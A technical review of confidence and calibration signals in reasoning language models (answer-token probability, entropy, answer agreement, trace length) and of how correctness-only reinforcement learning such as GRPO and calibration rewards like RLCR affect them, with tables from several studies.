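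$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Lower values mean higher confidence. Self-certainty is a related measure of how far each distribution is from uniform. Both can be computed from one run, but they require the full distribution at every step.

Answer agreement, defined here as the share of runs that give the most common answer, can be computed from the answers alone. Each run generates its own complete trace, and studies often use eight or ten runs.

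Trace length is the simplest signal. The score is $-T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, so a shorter trace counts as more confident. Computing the score requires one run.

Answer-token probability and agreement are already between 0 and 1, so researchers can compute their expected calibration error (ECE) directly. Average entropy and trace length can only rank answers until researchers convert them into probabilities using questions with known answers.

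### Why answer-token probability saturates

Once a trace contains an answer, the model mostly copies it. If the trace ends with "so the total is 18", the model gives 18 a probability close to 1 in its final answer, whether or not 18 is right.

The doubt has moved to an earlier point. The overall probability of an answer is an average over all the traces the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r).$$

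Suppose that 60% of a model's traces conclude that the answer is 12 and 40% conclude that it is 18, and that the model copies the conclusion with probability 0.99. Every run then has an answer-token probability of 0.99, but the overall probability of 12 is only about 0.6. Estimating that overall probability, the left-hand side of the equation, requires measuring agreement over many runs, because a single run cannot show how often the traces disagree.

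*The Cost of Reasoning*, from March 2026, compared the two signals in four vision-language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each model either to answer directly or to reason step by step first, on four sets of questions about images. Reasoning usually worsened the ECE of answer-token probability but always improved that of agreement over ten runs, as these values for MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, illustrate:

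| Model | Answer-token probability, direct | Answer-token probability, reasoning | Agreement, direct | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.242 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.234 | 0.126 |
| InternVL3-9B | 0.047 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.125 |

Changes in accuracy cannot explain the InternVL3-9B results. The model's single-run accuracy was 63.7% without reasoning and 62.6% with it, so the fourfold increase in ECE must come from the token probabilities. Its majority answers were right 66.0% of the time in both conditions, but the ECE based on agreement among repeated answers still fell.

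The study's main metric was the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly the error rate falls as a user discards the least confident answers. A ratio of 0 means the confidence ranking is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect. For Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, the ratio for answer-token probability fell from 0.432 with direct answers to 0.219 with prompted reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason, it was 0.011, barely better than discarding answers at random. Over the same three conditions, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.4% and 80.3%, and the ratio for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684 and 0.767.

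With prompted reasoning, the ratio for agreement improved for all four models on three of the question sets but fell for all four on the Oxford-IIIT Pet set, where the task is to name the breed of a cat or dog.

#### Evidence that the trace gives the answer away

*The Cost of Reasoning* calls the mechanism implicit answer conditioning and tests it in several ways. On MathVista, the probability of Qwen3-VL 8B's eventual answer rose as the trace progressed, at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Answers that appeared more often in the trace also had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers. Longer traces had lower probabilities on average, so length alone does not cause the increase.

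In the most direct test, the researchers masked every mention of the final answer in the trace and recomputed the probability of the same answer. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge as well as an image, this raised the rejection ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

Masking had a much weaker effect on MathVista, raising the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 for direct answers. One would expect this if the model can still infer the answer from the remaining steps, such as "9 + 9 =" when the number 18 is masked.

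Some results suggest that high answer-token probability can even be a sign of error. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, combined six signals in a statistical model that predicts whether an answer is right. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on answer-token probability was positive with thinking off and negative with thinking on. The negative weight means only that higher probability points towards error once the other five signals are known, though the paper's abstract describes it more broadly as the signal predicting error when reasoning is on. At 32 billion parameters, the weight was negative in both modes.

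### How repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer

Agreement works well if a model's mistakes differ from run to run. Suppose that the right answer to a problem is 12 and that two models each get it in four runs out of ten:

| | Answers in ten runs | Majority answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 12, 12, 12, 12, 10, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20 | 12 (right) | 0.4 |
| Concentrated errors | 12, 12, 12, 12, 18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 (wrong) | 0.6 |

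Both models are right 40% of the time on a single run. The vote is right when errors are scattered, and the low agreement signals doubt, but when errors are concentrated, the vote is wrong and agreement is higher. If all ten runs had given 18, agreement would be 1.0 and the answers would show no sign of a mistake.

Althoubi measured how concentrated errors are with a collision index, which is the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If a problem has $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ are the particular answer $a$, the index is

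$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

It is 0 for the scattered errors in the example and 1 for the concentrated ones. If the six wrong answers had been four 18s, a 15 and a 20, it would be $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$.

The study, from September 2026, ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B eight times on each question with thinking on and off. The weights were the same in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The collision index rose in all ten comparisons:

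| Question set | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests, so wrong answers coincide more often there in either mode.

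The thinking mode gets fewer problems wrong, and those it still gets wrong may be the ones with a tempting wrong answer, which could explain its higher index. To check this, Althoubi compared only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. Thinking still raised the index in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence comes mainly from their consistent direction.

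The paper also reports that thinking reduced the number of distinct answers, for example from 522 to 339 for the 8B model on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer distinct answers even if its mistakes are just as scattered.

#### What concentrated errors do to agreement

Thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6% across the ten comparisons. A user who takes the majority answer from a thinking model will therefore be right more often, but will have less warning when the answer is wrong.

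These two effects roughly cancelled out in how much voting helped. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four models or modes without extended reasoning on MATH-500. Voting over eight runs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point for the reasoning group and 3.5 points for the other. But the reasoning group had far fewer errors to fix, and voting corrected about a quarter of the errors in each group.

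Agreement still ranked answers well, though slightly worse with thinking on. These are its AUROCs:

| Model | Question sets | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other four | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-32B | Other four | 0.893 | 0.830 |

The loss was small and did not appear on every question set. Part of the lower AUROC on the other sets, in both modes, comes from lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which no confidence signal can separate from unlucky ones. For example, Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of only 0.605 on GPQA-Diamond. It got 38.6% of the four-option questions right, and if it either knew an answer or guessed at random, about half of those right answers were lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that even a perfect confidence signal could reach an AUROC of only 0.735 under that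 assumption.

The two studies have different baselines, which may be why they seem to disagree about how reasoning affects the agreement among repeated answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, a model without reasoning wrote just the answer, usually one to four tokens. On the expert-level MMMU-Pro-Vision questions, Gemma 3 4B's ten answers to each question nearly always matched, although fewer than a fifth were right. Its accuracy plus ECE implies an average agreement of about 0.94, which fell to about 0.75 when the model reasoned first. In Althoubi's study, the models still wrote out solutions with thinking off, averaging 1,674 tokens for the 8B model and 1,135 for the 32B model.

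Agreement therefore seems to be more informative when a model writes some reasoning than when it writes none, but it may be slightly less informative with a much longer trace than with an ordinary worked solution. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is a partial exception, since its agreement ranked answers slightly better than that of the prompted chat version on three of the four image sets. The two models have different weights, though, so trace length may not explain the difference.

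The method's main limit is errors that repeat in every run, which also occur in chat models. Althoubi cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who separated errors that stayed the same over fifteen samples from those that varied. A measure based on disagreement between samples detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.882, but the constant errors with an AUROC of 0.461, slightly worse than chance. Althoubi also cites Ding (2026), who found that the chat model GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where agreement between its answers was above 0.8. This figure is approximate because Ding's data came from runs that students submitted for a course, without a record of the exact model versions.

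### What the rest of the trace adds

Earlier tokens may reflect the model's uncertainty even if the last few no longer do. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) examines how uncertainty changes over a trace in five small models, using the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the logic puzzles of ProntoQA. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, are reasoning models.

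They computed three measures of uncertainty at each token. The first was the entropy of the next-token distribution. The second was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. This measure is highest when $p$ is one half. The third estimated how much $p$ would change if the model's weights were slightly different. They calculated each measure both for the next token and for the answer the model would eventually give.

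This produced six curves per trace. Five numbers summarised each curve: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier then learned to predict from these 30 numbers whether the final answer was right.

The resulting AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.727 and 0.807, depending on the model. Wrong traces were generally more uncertain throughout, and their uncertainty usually fell less steeply. The next-token curves were more informative than the curves for the eventual answer. For the distilled DeepSeek model, a classifier using only the next-token curves had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.642 for one using only the answer curves. The trace therefore contains information about errors that is not in the answer's probability, even when researchers track that probability from the start.

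It is less clear whether the shape of the curve adds much to a simple average. For the distilled DeepSeek model, the profile had an AUROC of 0.786 on GSM8K, compared with 0.703 for self-certainty. For Qwen3-0.6B, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.727 and 0.728. The comparison also favours the profile, because its classifier was trained on answers marked right or wrong, whereas self-certainty needs no training.

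The profile could be useful for stopping a bad trace early. With only the first 300 tokens of each trace, AUROC on GSM8K was as high as 0.801. However, a chat model's solution to a school mathematics problem may not be much longer than 300 tokens, so long traces on hard problems would be a better test. The entropy curve comes from the original run, but the curves for the eventual answer need an extra forward and backward pass through the network at every step.

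Grünefeld and colleagues did not compare the profile with trace length. Wrong traces tend to be longer, so a signal that appears to measure uncertainty may partly be measuring length.

### Trace length

Models tend to write more on problems they find hard, and they get more of those problems wrong. *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), by Devic, Peale and colleagues, argues that reasoning training makes length a useful signal. Althoubi reports that they found AUROCs of 0.62–0.79 for reasoning models and only 0.56–0.60 for base models, and concluded that the training fundamentally changes how length relates to correctness.

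Althoubi disputes that conclusion. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 in all eight models and modes tested. The average was 0.872 with extended reasoning and 0.878 without it, and Gemma 3 27B, a chat model, had the highest value. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would matter more in reasoning models, and reports that the prediction failed.

Question format may explain why the two studies disagree. Devic and colleagues used mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where a chat model's responses are all about equally long. On open-ended mathematics, even a chat model writes longer solutions to harder problems. In Althoubi's data, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Length can therefore be informative without reasoning training, though such training may still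 help on questions that a chat model would answer in a sentence.

Length was also less reliable outside MATH-500, with an AUROC 0.079 to 0.220 lower for every model on the other four question sets combined. Althoubi describes this as a failure to carry over to new domains, but two of those four sets are multiple-choice, so the format probably explains part of the drop. Length had its highest AUROC, 0.965, on the AMC competition problems, which also count as out of domain.

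Other signals can reflect trace length. A count of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's traces on MATH-500 had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi statistically removed the effect of length. Hedges in a trace affect the confidence a model states, but counting them here adds no information beyond a token count.

#### Comparing traces of similar length

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured how much information various signals contain beyond response length. They tested newer reasoning models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral 1.1) on mathematics, science and factual questions. For each question set, they divided the responses into ten groups by length and calculated AUROC within each group.

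| Signal | Extra cost | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | None | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average entropy | None | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Self-certainty | None | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten runs | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | None | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Length falls almost to chance by construction, while average entropy loses very little, so average entropy contains information that length does not. Semantic entropy is a form of agreement that groups answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. It needed ten runs but did no better than average entropy, perhaps partly because it doesn't check whether the answer being evaluated belongs to the largest group.

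U-Lens, Braun and colleagues' own method, measures how strongly the model's internal activations at the end of the trace point towards words of doubt such as "unclear" or "contradictory", and multiplies the result by average entropy. It requires access to the activations but doesn't require questions with known answers. It does modestly better than average entropy, and all the AUROCs in the table are well below those Althoubi found for agreement on MATH-500.

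#### Lengthening a trace without adding information

The comparison of similar lengths is observational, so Braun and colleagues also changed the trace length directly. They took 24 short factual questions that Gemma 4 could answer without reasoning, such as the colour of snow, and filled the trace with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, for up to 20,000 tokens. They kept the answer the same and confirmed each time that it was still the model's most likely answer. Counting is irrelevant to these questions, so a good confidence signal should stay the same.

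Signals that sum uncertainty over tokens rose steadily, because each number in the sequence added a little more. Signals that average over tokens, such as average entropy and self-certainty, made the model look more certain, because counting is very predictable and moved them towards its typical values. For example, adding 9,000 tokens with near-zero entropy to a 1,000-token trace with an average entropy of 0.5 lowers the average to about 0.05, although the model has learned nothing. The activation-based part of U-Lens changed modestly and then levelled off.

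Real traces also contain predictable passages, such as repeated equations or a restatement of the question, though none consists of counting to 20,000. Repetition could therefore make a model appear more certain when measured by average entropy but less certain when measured by trace length. The test did not measure the probability of the answer tokens. Braun and colleagues' "maximum softmax probability" is the probability of the first generated token, which explains why it barely changed.

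### Which signal suits which use

Answer-token probability is a good default for a model that answers directly. Of the three signals compared in *The Cost of Reasoning*, it had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning. With reasoning, agreement among repeated answers had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16. Agreement is therefore a good starting point for estimating the probability that a reasoning model's answer is correct, when the model can be run several times.

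Sampling repeated answers can take many tokens. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B averaged about 7,100 tokens per question with thinking on, so eight runs would take roughly 57,000, compared with 1,700 for a single run with thinking off. The runs are independent, so a user can do them in parallel, and fewer runs still give a usable but coarser estimate.

A plain majority vote is enough for choosing the best answer from several runs. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident runs, using seven methods on eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests, and weighting left the answer unchanged 98.5% of the time.

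If the model can be run only once per question, average entropy over the trace is a reasonable way to decide which answers to check, provided the model's token probabilities are available. Trace length is the fallback for closed models. It works best on open-ended mathematics, and a threshold chosen on one kind of question may fail on another. A trace profile suits a system that can stop and restart unpromising runs, if its operator has enough graded answers to train the classifier.

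Signals that need training should be tested on the model and questions they will be used for. Althoubi's combination of six signals had an ECE of 0.097 on Olmo 3 models when fitted to that family, but 0.343 on the same models when fitted to Gemma 3. Braun and colleagues found a similar problem with probes that predict correctness from activations. For Gemma 4, the average AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.81 on the question set used for training to 0.65 on the others.

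These signals, even together, are not sufficient when a confident mistake would have serious consequences. A model that makes the same error in every run can still have high agreement between its answers, a short trace and low entropy. Catching that error takes evidence from outside the model, such as a search result or a calculation run as code.

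## What correctness-only reinforcement learning does to uncertainty

Token probabilities and answer agreement depend on how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Correctness-only reinforcement learning tends to narrow that spread, and several papers conclude that it makes models overconfident. Yet Zeng and colleagues found a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in reinforcement-trained models than in the distilled models used as their starting points. Much of this disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

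### The incentive to guess

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. A penalty of 0.25 for each wrong answer would lower the guess's average reward to 0, the same as abstaining. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

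Kalai's group is mainly concerned with benchmarks, which developers want their models to score well on. In correctness-only reinforcement learning, the same rule is the training signal itself. The usual algorithm is the one that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It moves the probability of each response up or down according to an advantage, which for response $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

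$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the responses to that question. If two of eight responses are right, each of those has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. An abstention among the six gets the same −0.58 as a wrong answer.

If none of the eight responses is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore encourages guessing only on questions the model sometimes gets right, and a habit of guessing on impossible questions would have to generalize from those. This may be one reason abstention recall fell by only 1 or 2 points at the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3.

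Guessing doesn't harm calibration if the model states a suitably low confidence, but a correctness-only reward is the same for a given guess whether the model states 20% or 95% confidence. As Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, nothing in the objective lowers the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

A short calculation shows how little the reward affects stated confidence directly. If a response ends with a confidence $c$, the answer before it has already determined the advantage $A$. Let $\pi(c)$ be the probability that the model states $c$ at that point. With freshly sampled responses, the average update to the model's choice of confidence is

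$$A\sum_c \pi(c)\,\nabla \log \pi(c) = A\,\nabla \sum_c \pi(c) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Individual samples still add noise, and changes elsewhere in the model can shift stated confidence as a side effect. In Fan and colleagues' tests, stated confidence clustered on a handful of values before any reinforcement learning, and it still did after GRPO.

### Token probabilities during training

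In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, as they trained it with GRPO on the DeepScaleR collection of mathematics problems. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

The paper's account of this test does not name the confidence signal, but the other results suggest it was token probabilities. Over the same training run, a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and these values match the paper's averages for token probabilities over five sets of mathematics problems. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

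It is less clear how the researchers turned token probabilities into one number. The published formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, but a 1,000-token solution could only reach 0.88 if its tokens typically had probabilities of about 0.9999. The researchers may have averaged over all the tokens or used only those in the final answer. An average of 0.98 over the whole response would mean the text had become very predictable, not that the model was 98% sure of the answer. If they used only the answer tokens, the value would have been close to 1 anyway because the model had already written out the solution.

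Even if we treat these values as probabilities of being right, the model did not become more overconfident on AIME 2024. Its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy fell from about 0.61 to 0.56. The paper reports lower ECE values for this set, 0.461 before training and 0.370 after, but ECE cannot be smaller than this gap when both are computed from the same confidences. The training curve and the main results probably used different calculations.

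These are the averages over the five mathematics sets, recalculated from the results for each set because two of the printed averages do not match them:

| Confidence signal | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
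| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both signals. The paper's claim that calibration got worse depends on positive calibration error, which is ECE counted only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. By that definition it can't be larger than ECE, yet for token probabilities after training, positive calibration error is 0.362 and ECE is 0.263. The researchers must have calculated it some other way, perhaps by dividing by the number of answers in the overconfident bins alone. Until the calculation is clear, the rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362 is weak evidence that calibration got worse.

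The fall in AUROC is a better reason for concern, because after training, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But in programming, AUROC rose on all three test sets. In further tests on mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, GRPO lowered ECE in nine of ten comparisons.

### Does the reward favour a single response?

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect overconfidence. For a question $x$ with a set of correct responses $\mathcal{Y}^+$, the expected reward is

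$$J = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x).$$

An entropy term rewards a model for spreading out its probabilities. Their proposition is that without one, any optimal model puts all its probability on one correct response, which they call mode collapse.

The proposition is too strong, because concentrating on a single correct response is only one of the optimal solutions. If two responses are correct, a model that writes each of them half the time gets an average reward of 1, and so does a model that always writes the first. According to the detailed proof in the appendix, every distribution over correct responses does equally well.

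There is a better argument for narrowing, which concerns the path that training takes. In a simplified model with a separate adjustable score $\eta_y$ for each response, the gradient of the reward is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_y} = \pi(y)\,(r_y - J).$$

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses a formula of this form to explain why training rarely promotes confidence values that a model seldom states. The formula also applies to whole responses. Suppose two correct responses start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and all the others are wrong, so $J = 0.4$. The gradients are then 0.18 and 0.06, so the gap between the two responses widens. Both gradients shrink to zero as $J$ approaches 1, so training can end with the model still producing both responses.

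The original GRPO also penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, which limits the narrowing. Ma's group set this penalty to zero, as some other recent work has done.

Even if a model collapses completely onto one correct response to a question, it is perfectly calibrated on that question, because it is certain and right. It becomes overconfident only if it is also too certain on other questions that it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that a small change to a question can change the correct answer while hardly changing the model's probabilities, so the model carries its certainty over to a question where its response is wrong. This could well happen, but we can't tell from their argument how often.

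A correctness-only reward favours overconfidence when the model is unsure of the answer. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If the model answers A 60% of the time, it is right on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the questions. If it always answers A, it is right on 60%. The expected reward is therefore highest only when the model answers A on every run, even though A is wrong for 40% of the questions. The model could still state a confidence of 60%, but the agreement between its runs would no longer show any doubt.

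### Ranking right and wrong responses

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found that GRPO made token probabilities worse at ranking correct responses above incorrect ones. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 problems from DeepScaleR. As accuracy improved, the AUROC of confidence based on the average log-probability of a response's tokens fell steadily. On AIME 2025, the final AUROC was 0.63 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

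They used the stricter form of AUROC, calculated separately for each question and then averaged. They did not report ECE, because average token probability does not estimate the chance that an answer is right.

Their theoretical analysis compares pairs of responses to the same question, one right and one wrong. To a first approximation, GRPO maximises the average gap between the log-probability of the right response and that of the wrong one, and every increase in a gap counts equally. A model with gaps of +3 and −1 on two pairs therefore has the same average as a model with gaps of +1 on both, although only the second model ranks both pairs correctly. Training with GRPO can improve the objective while the model's ranking gets worse.

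The theorem doesn't imply that ranking must get worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the observed decline to overfitting on easy problems, which sharpens the model's distribution and makes both right and wrong responses more probable.

Details of the algorithm can also affect calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that perturbing a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. ECE was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without the division by $\sigma_r$. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms did about as well as the modified GRPO.

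Rewards vary more when a confident prediction turns out wrong, so dividing by that larger spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence once most of the model's predictions are above 50%.

This experiment is weak evidence about the effect of a correctness-only reward, because its reward was the log-likelihood of the observed outcome, which favours accurate probabilities. Ma and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that training on checkable rewards harms calibration. The experiment does show that a flawed algorithm can harm calibration even when the reward encourages it. The same flaw cannot explain the decline in ranking that Wang's group found, because they had removed the division from their version of GRPO.

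### Why pretraining can calibrate answer agreement

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* examines why a pretrained model would be calibrated at all. It measures answer agreement over 50 responses to each question, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and checks whether the majority answer is right.

The explanation begins with a miscalibrated model. Suppose that, on questions where 70% of its responses agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its training loss by scaling down the probability of every wording of the majority answer on those questions. If the share falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the part of the loss that depends on it falls from

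$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

to

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. It assumes that pretraining makes any improvement the model can easily learn.

How easy the adjustment is depends on how well the model can predict its own answers. It writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to start changing its probabilities at the first token. To do that, it must already be able to predict fairly well how its answers would be distributed, though not which answer is correct. The paper proves only weaker versions of this step and of the assumption about pretraining, and presents the full argument as a conjecture.

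Reinforcement learning can break this mechanism because its reward does not encourage the model to give each answer as often as it is correct. In the example of indistinguishable questions, next-token training would lead the model to answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, while a correctness reward favours answering A every time.

Chain-of-thought reasoning can break calibration for another reason. Calibration is expected to come from an adjustment the model makes at the start, which requires predicting its final answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually cannot predict that answer until it has done the work, which is also why reasoning is useful there.

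The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two mathematics datasets. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of size. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

The pretrained and instruction-trained models were both poorly calibrated on mathematics when they used chain-of-thought reasoning, but the pretrained models were *under*confident. On GSM8K's school problems, their majority answer was almost always right, although the majority was often weak. Reinforcement learning that narrows the range of answers could therefore improve the calibration of answer agreement before the narrowing goes too far. With reasoning, the instruction-trained models were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder mathematics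 set.

To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons for five pretrained Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. Models that learned to do this more accurately also tended to be better calibrated, as the theory predicts.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is less direct because the study did not isolate a correctness-only stage. Its instruction-trained models had gone through various mixtures of training, and the closest matched comparison, between three versions of one Mistral model, used training on preferred and rejected answers. The study's theory also covers only confidence estimated from repeated sampling, not the confidence a model states.

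### Why the findings on reinforcement learning disagree

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) is the most recent paper to measure stated confidence before and after correctness-only training. The model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on mathematics and tested on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, most of them factual. Even before training, it stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses to the training problems.

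The table below compares these results with those of Ma and colleagues, who used five mathematics sets, and Zeng and colleagues, who used AIME. All rows use stated confidence. Implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

| Starting model | Questions | Change in accuracy | Change in implied confidence | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Five mathematics sets | +0.110 | +0.047 | −0.063 | −0.077 |
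| Qwen3-8B | Eight mathematics sets | +0.048 | +0.020 | −0.028 | +0.013 |
| Qwen3-8B | Eight other sets | −0.015 | +0.031 | +0.046 | −0.015 |
| R1-Distill-14B | AIME | +0.110 | −0.010 | −0.120 | +0.026 |
| R1-Distill-32B | AIME | −0.144 | −0.201 | −0.057 | +0.115 |

On mathematics, ECE fell in all four comparisons, in three of them mainly because accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B became slightly more confident in both of its comparisons, but its accuracy rose by more than twice as much. On the eight other test sets, its confidence rose by a similar amount while its accuracy fell slightly, so ECE got worse. The same training can therefore appear to improve or harm calibration, depending on whether the test questions resemble the training problems.

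Ma's and Zeng's groups appear to conflict mostly because they emphasized different measures. Zeng's group reported the ECE of stated confidence, which also improved in Ma's results. Ma's group stressed the rise in token probabilities, which Zeng's group did not measure.

The effect also depends on the starting model. A pretrained model giving short answers can have well-calibrated answer agreement, so further training can worsen that calibration more than it can improve it. The distilled models and Qwen3-8B were already overconfident on mathematics, so even a small gain in accuracy could lower their ECE.

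Skywork-32B, in the last row, is the exception because its stated confidence fell more than its accuracy did. Zeng and colleagues take results like this as a sign that reinforcement learning encourages more trustworthy self-assessment. But the reward did not directly favor lower stated confidence, so the drop was probably a side effect. Training may have put more doubts into the reasoning traces, on which stated confidence depends.

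That could also help explain why AUROC rose for the distilled models but fell in Ma's experiment. The distilled models had learned from long traces and could write up to 32,000 tokens. Ma's model had thinking mode off and a 3,000-token limit during training, which left it less room to reconsider an answer. Running the same reinforcement learning on one model with thinking on and off would test this explanation.

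## Rewards that train calibrated confidence

Since a correctness-only reward ignores stated confidence, the most direct remedy is to score the confidence as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes a trace, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence $c$. If the outcome $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

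$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

### Proper scoring rules

The squared gap in this reward is the Brier score of a single answer, and the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

Suppose that a model's answer has a 20% chance of being correct, so $p = 0.2$. If the model states a confidence of 0.2, its average reward is 0.04, and if it states 0.9, its average reward is −0.45. The average reward is always highest when the stated confidence equals $p$. That highest reward is $p^2$, so a model that states its confidence accurately still earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

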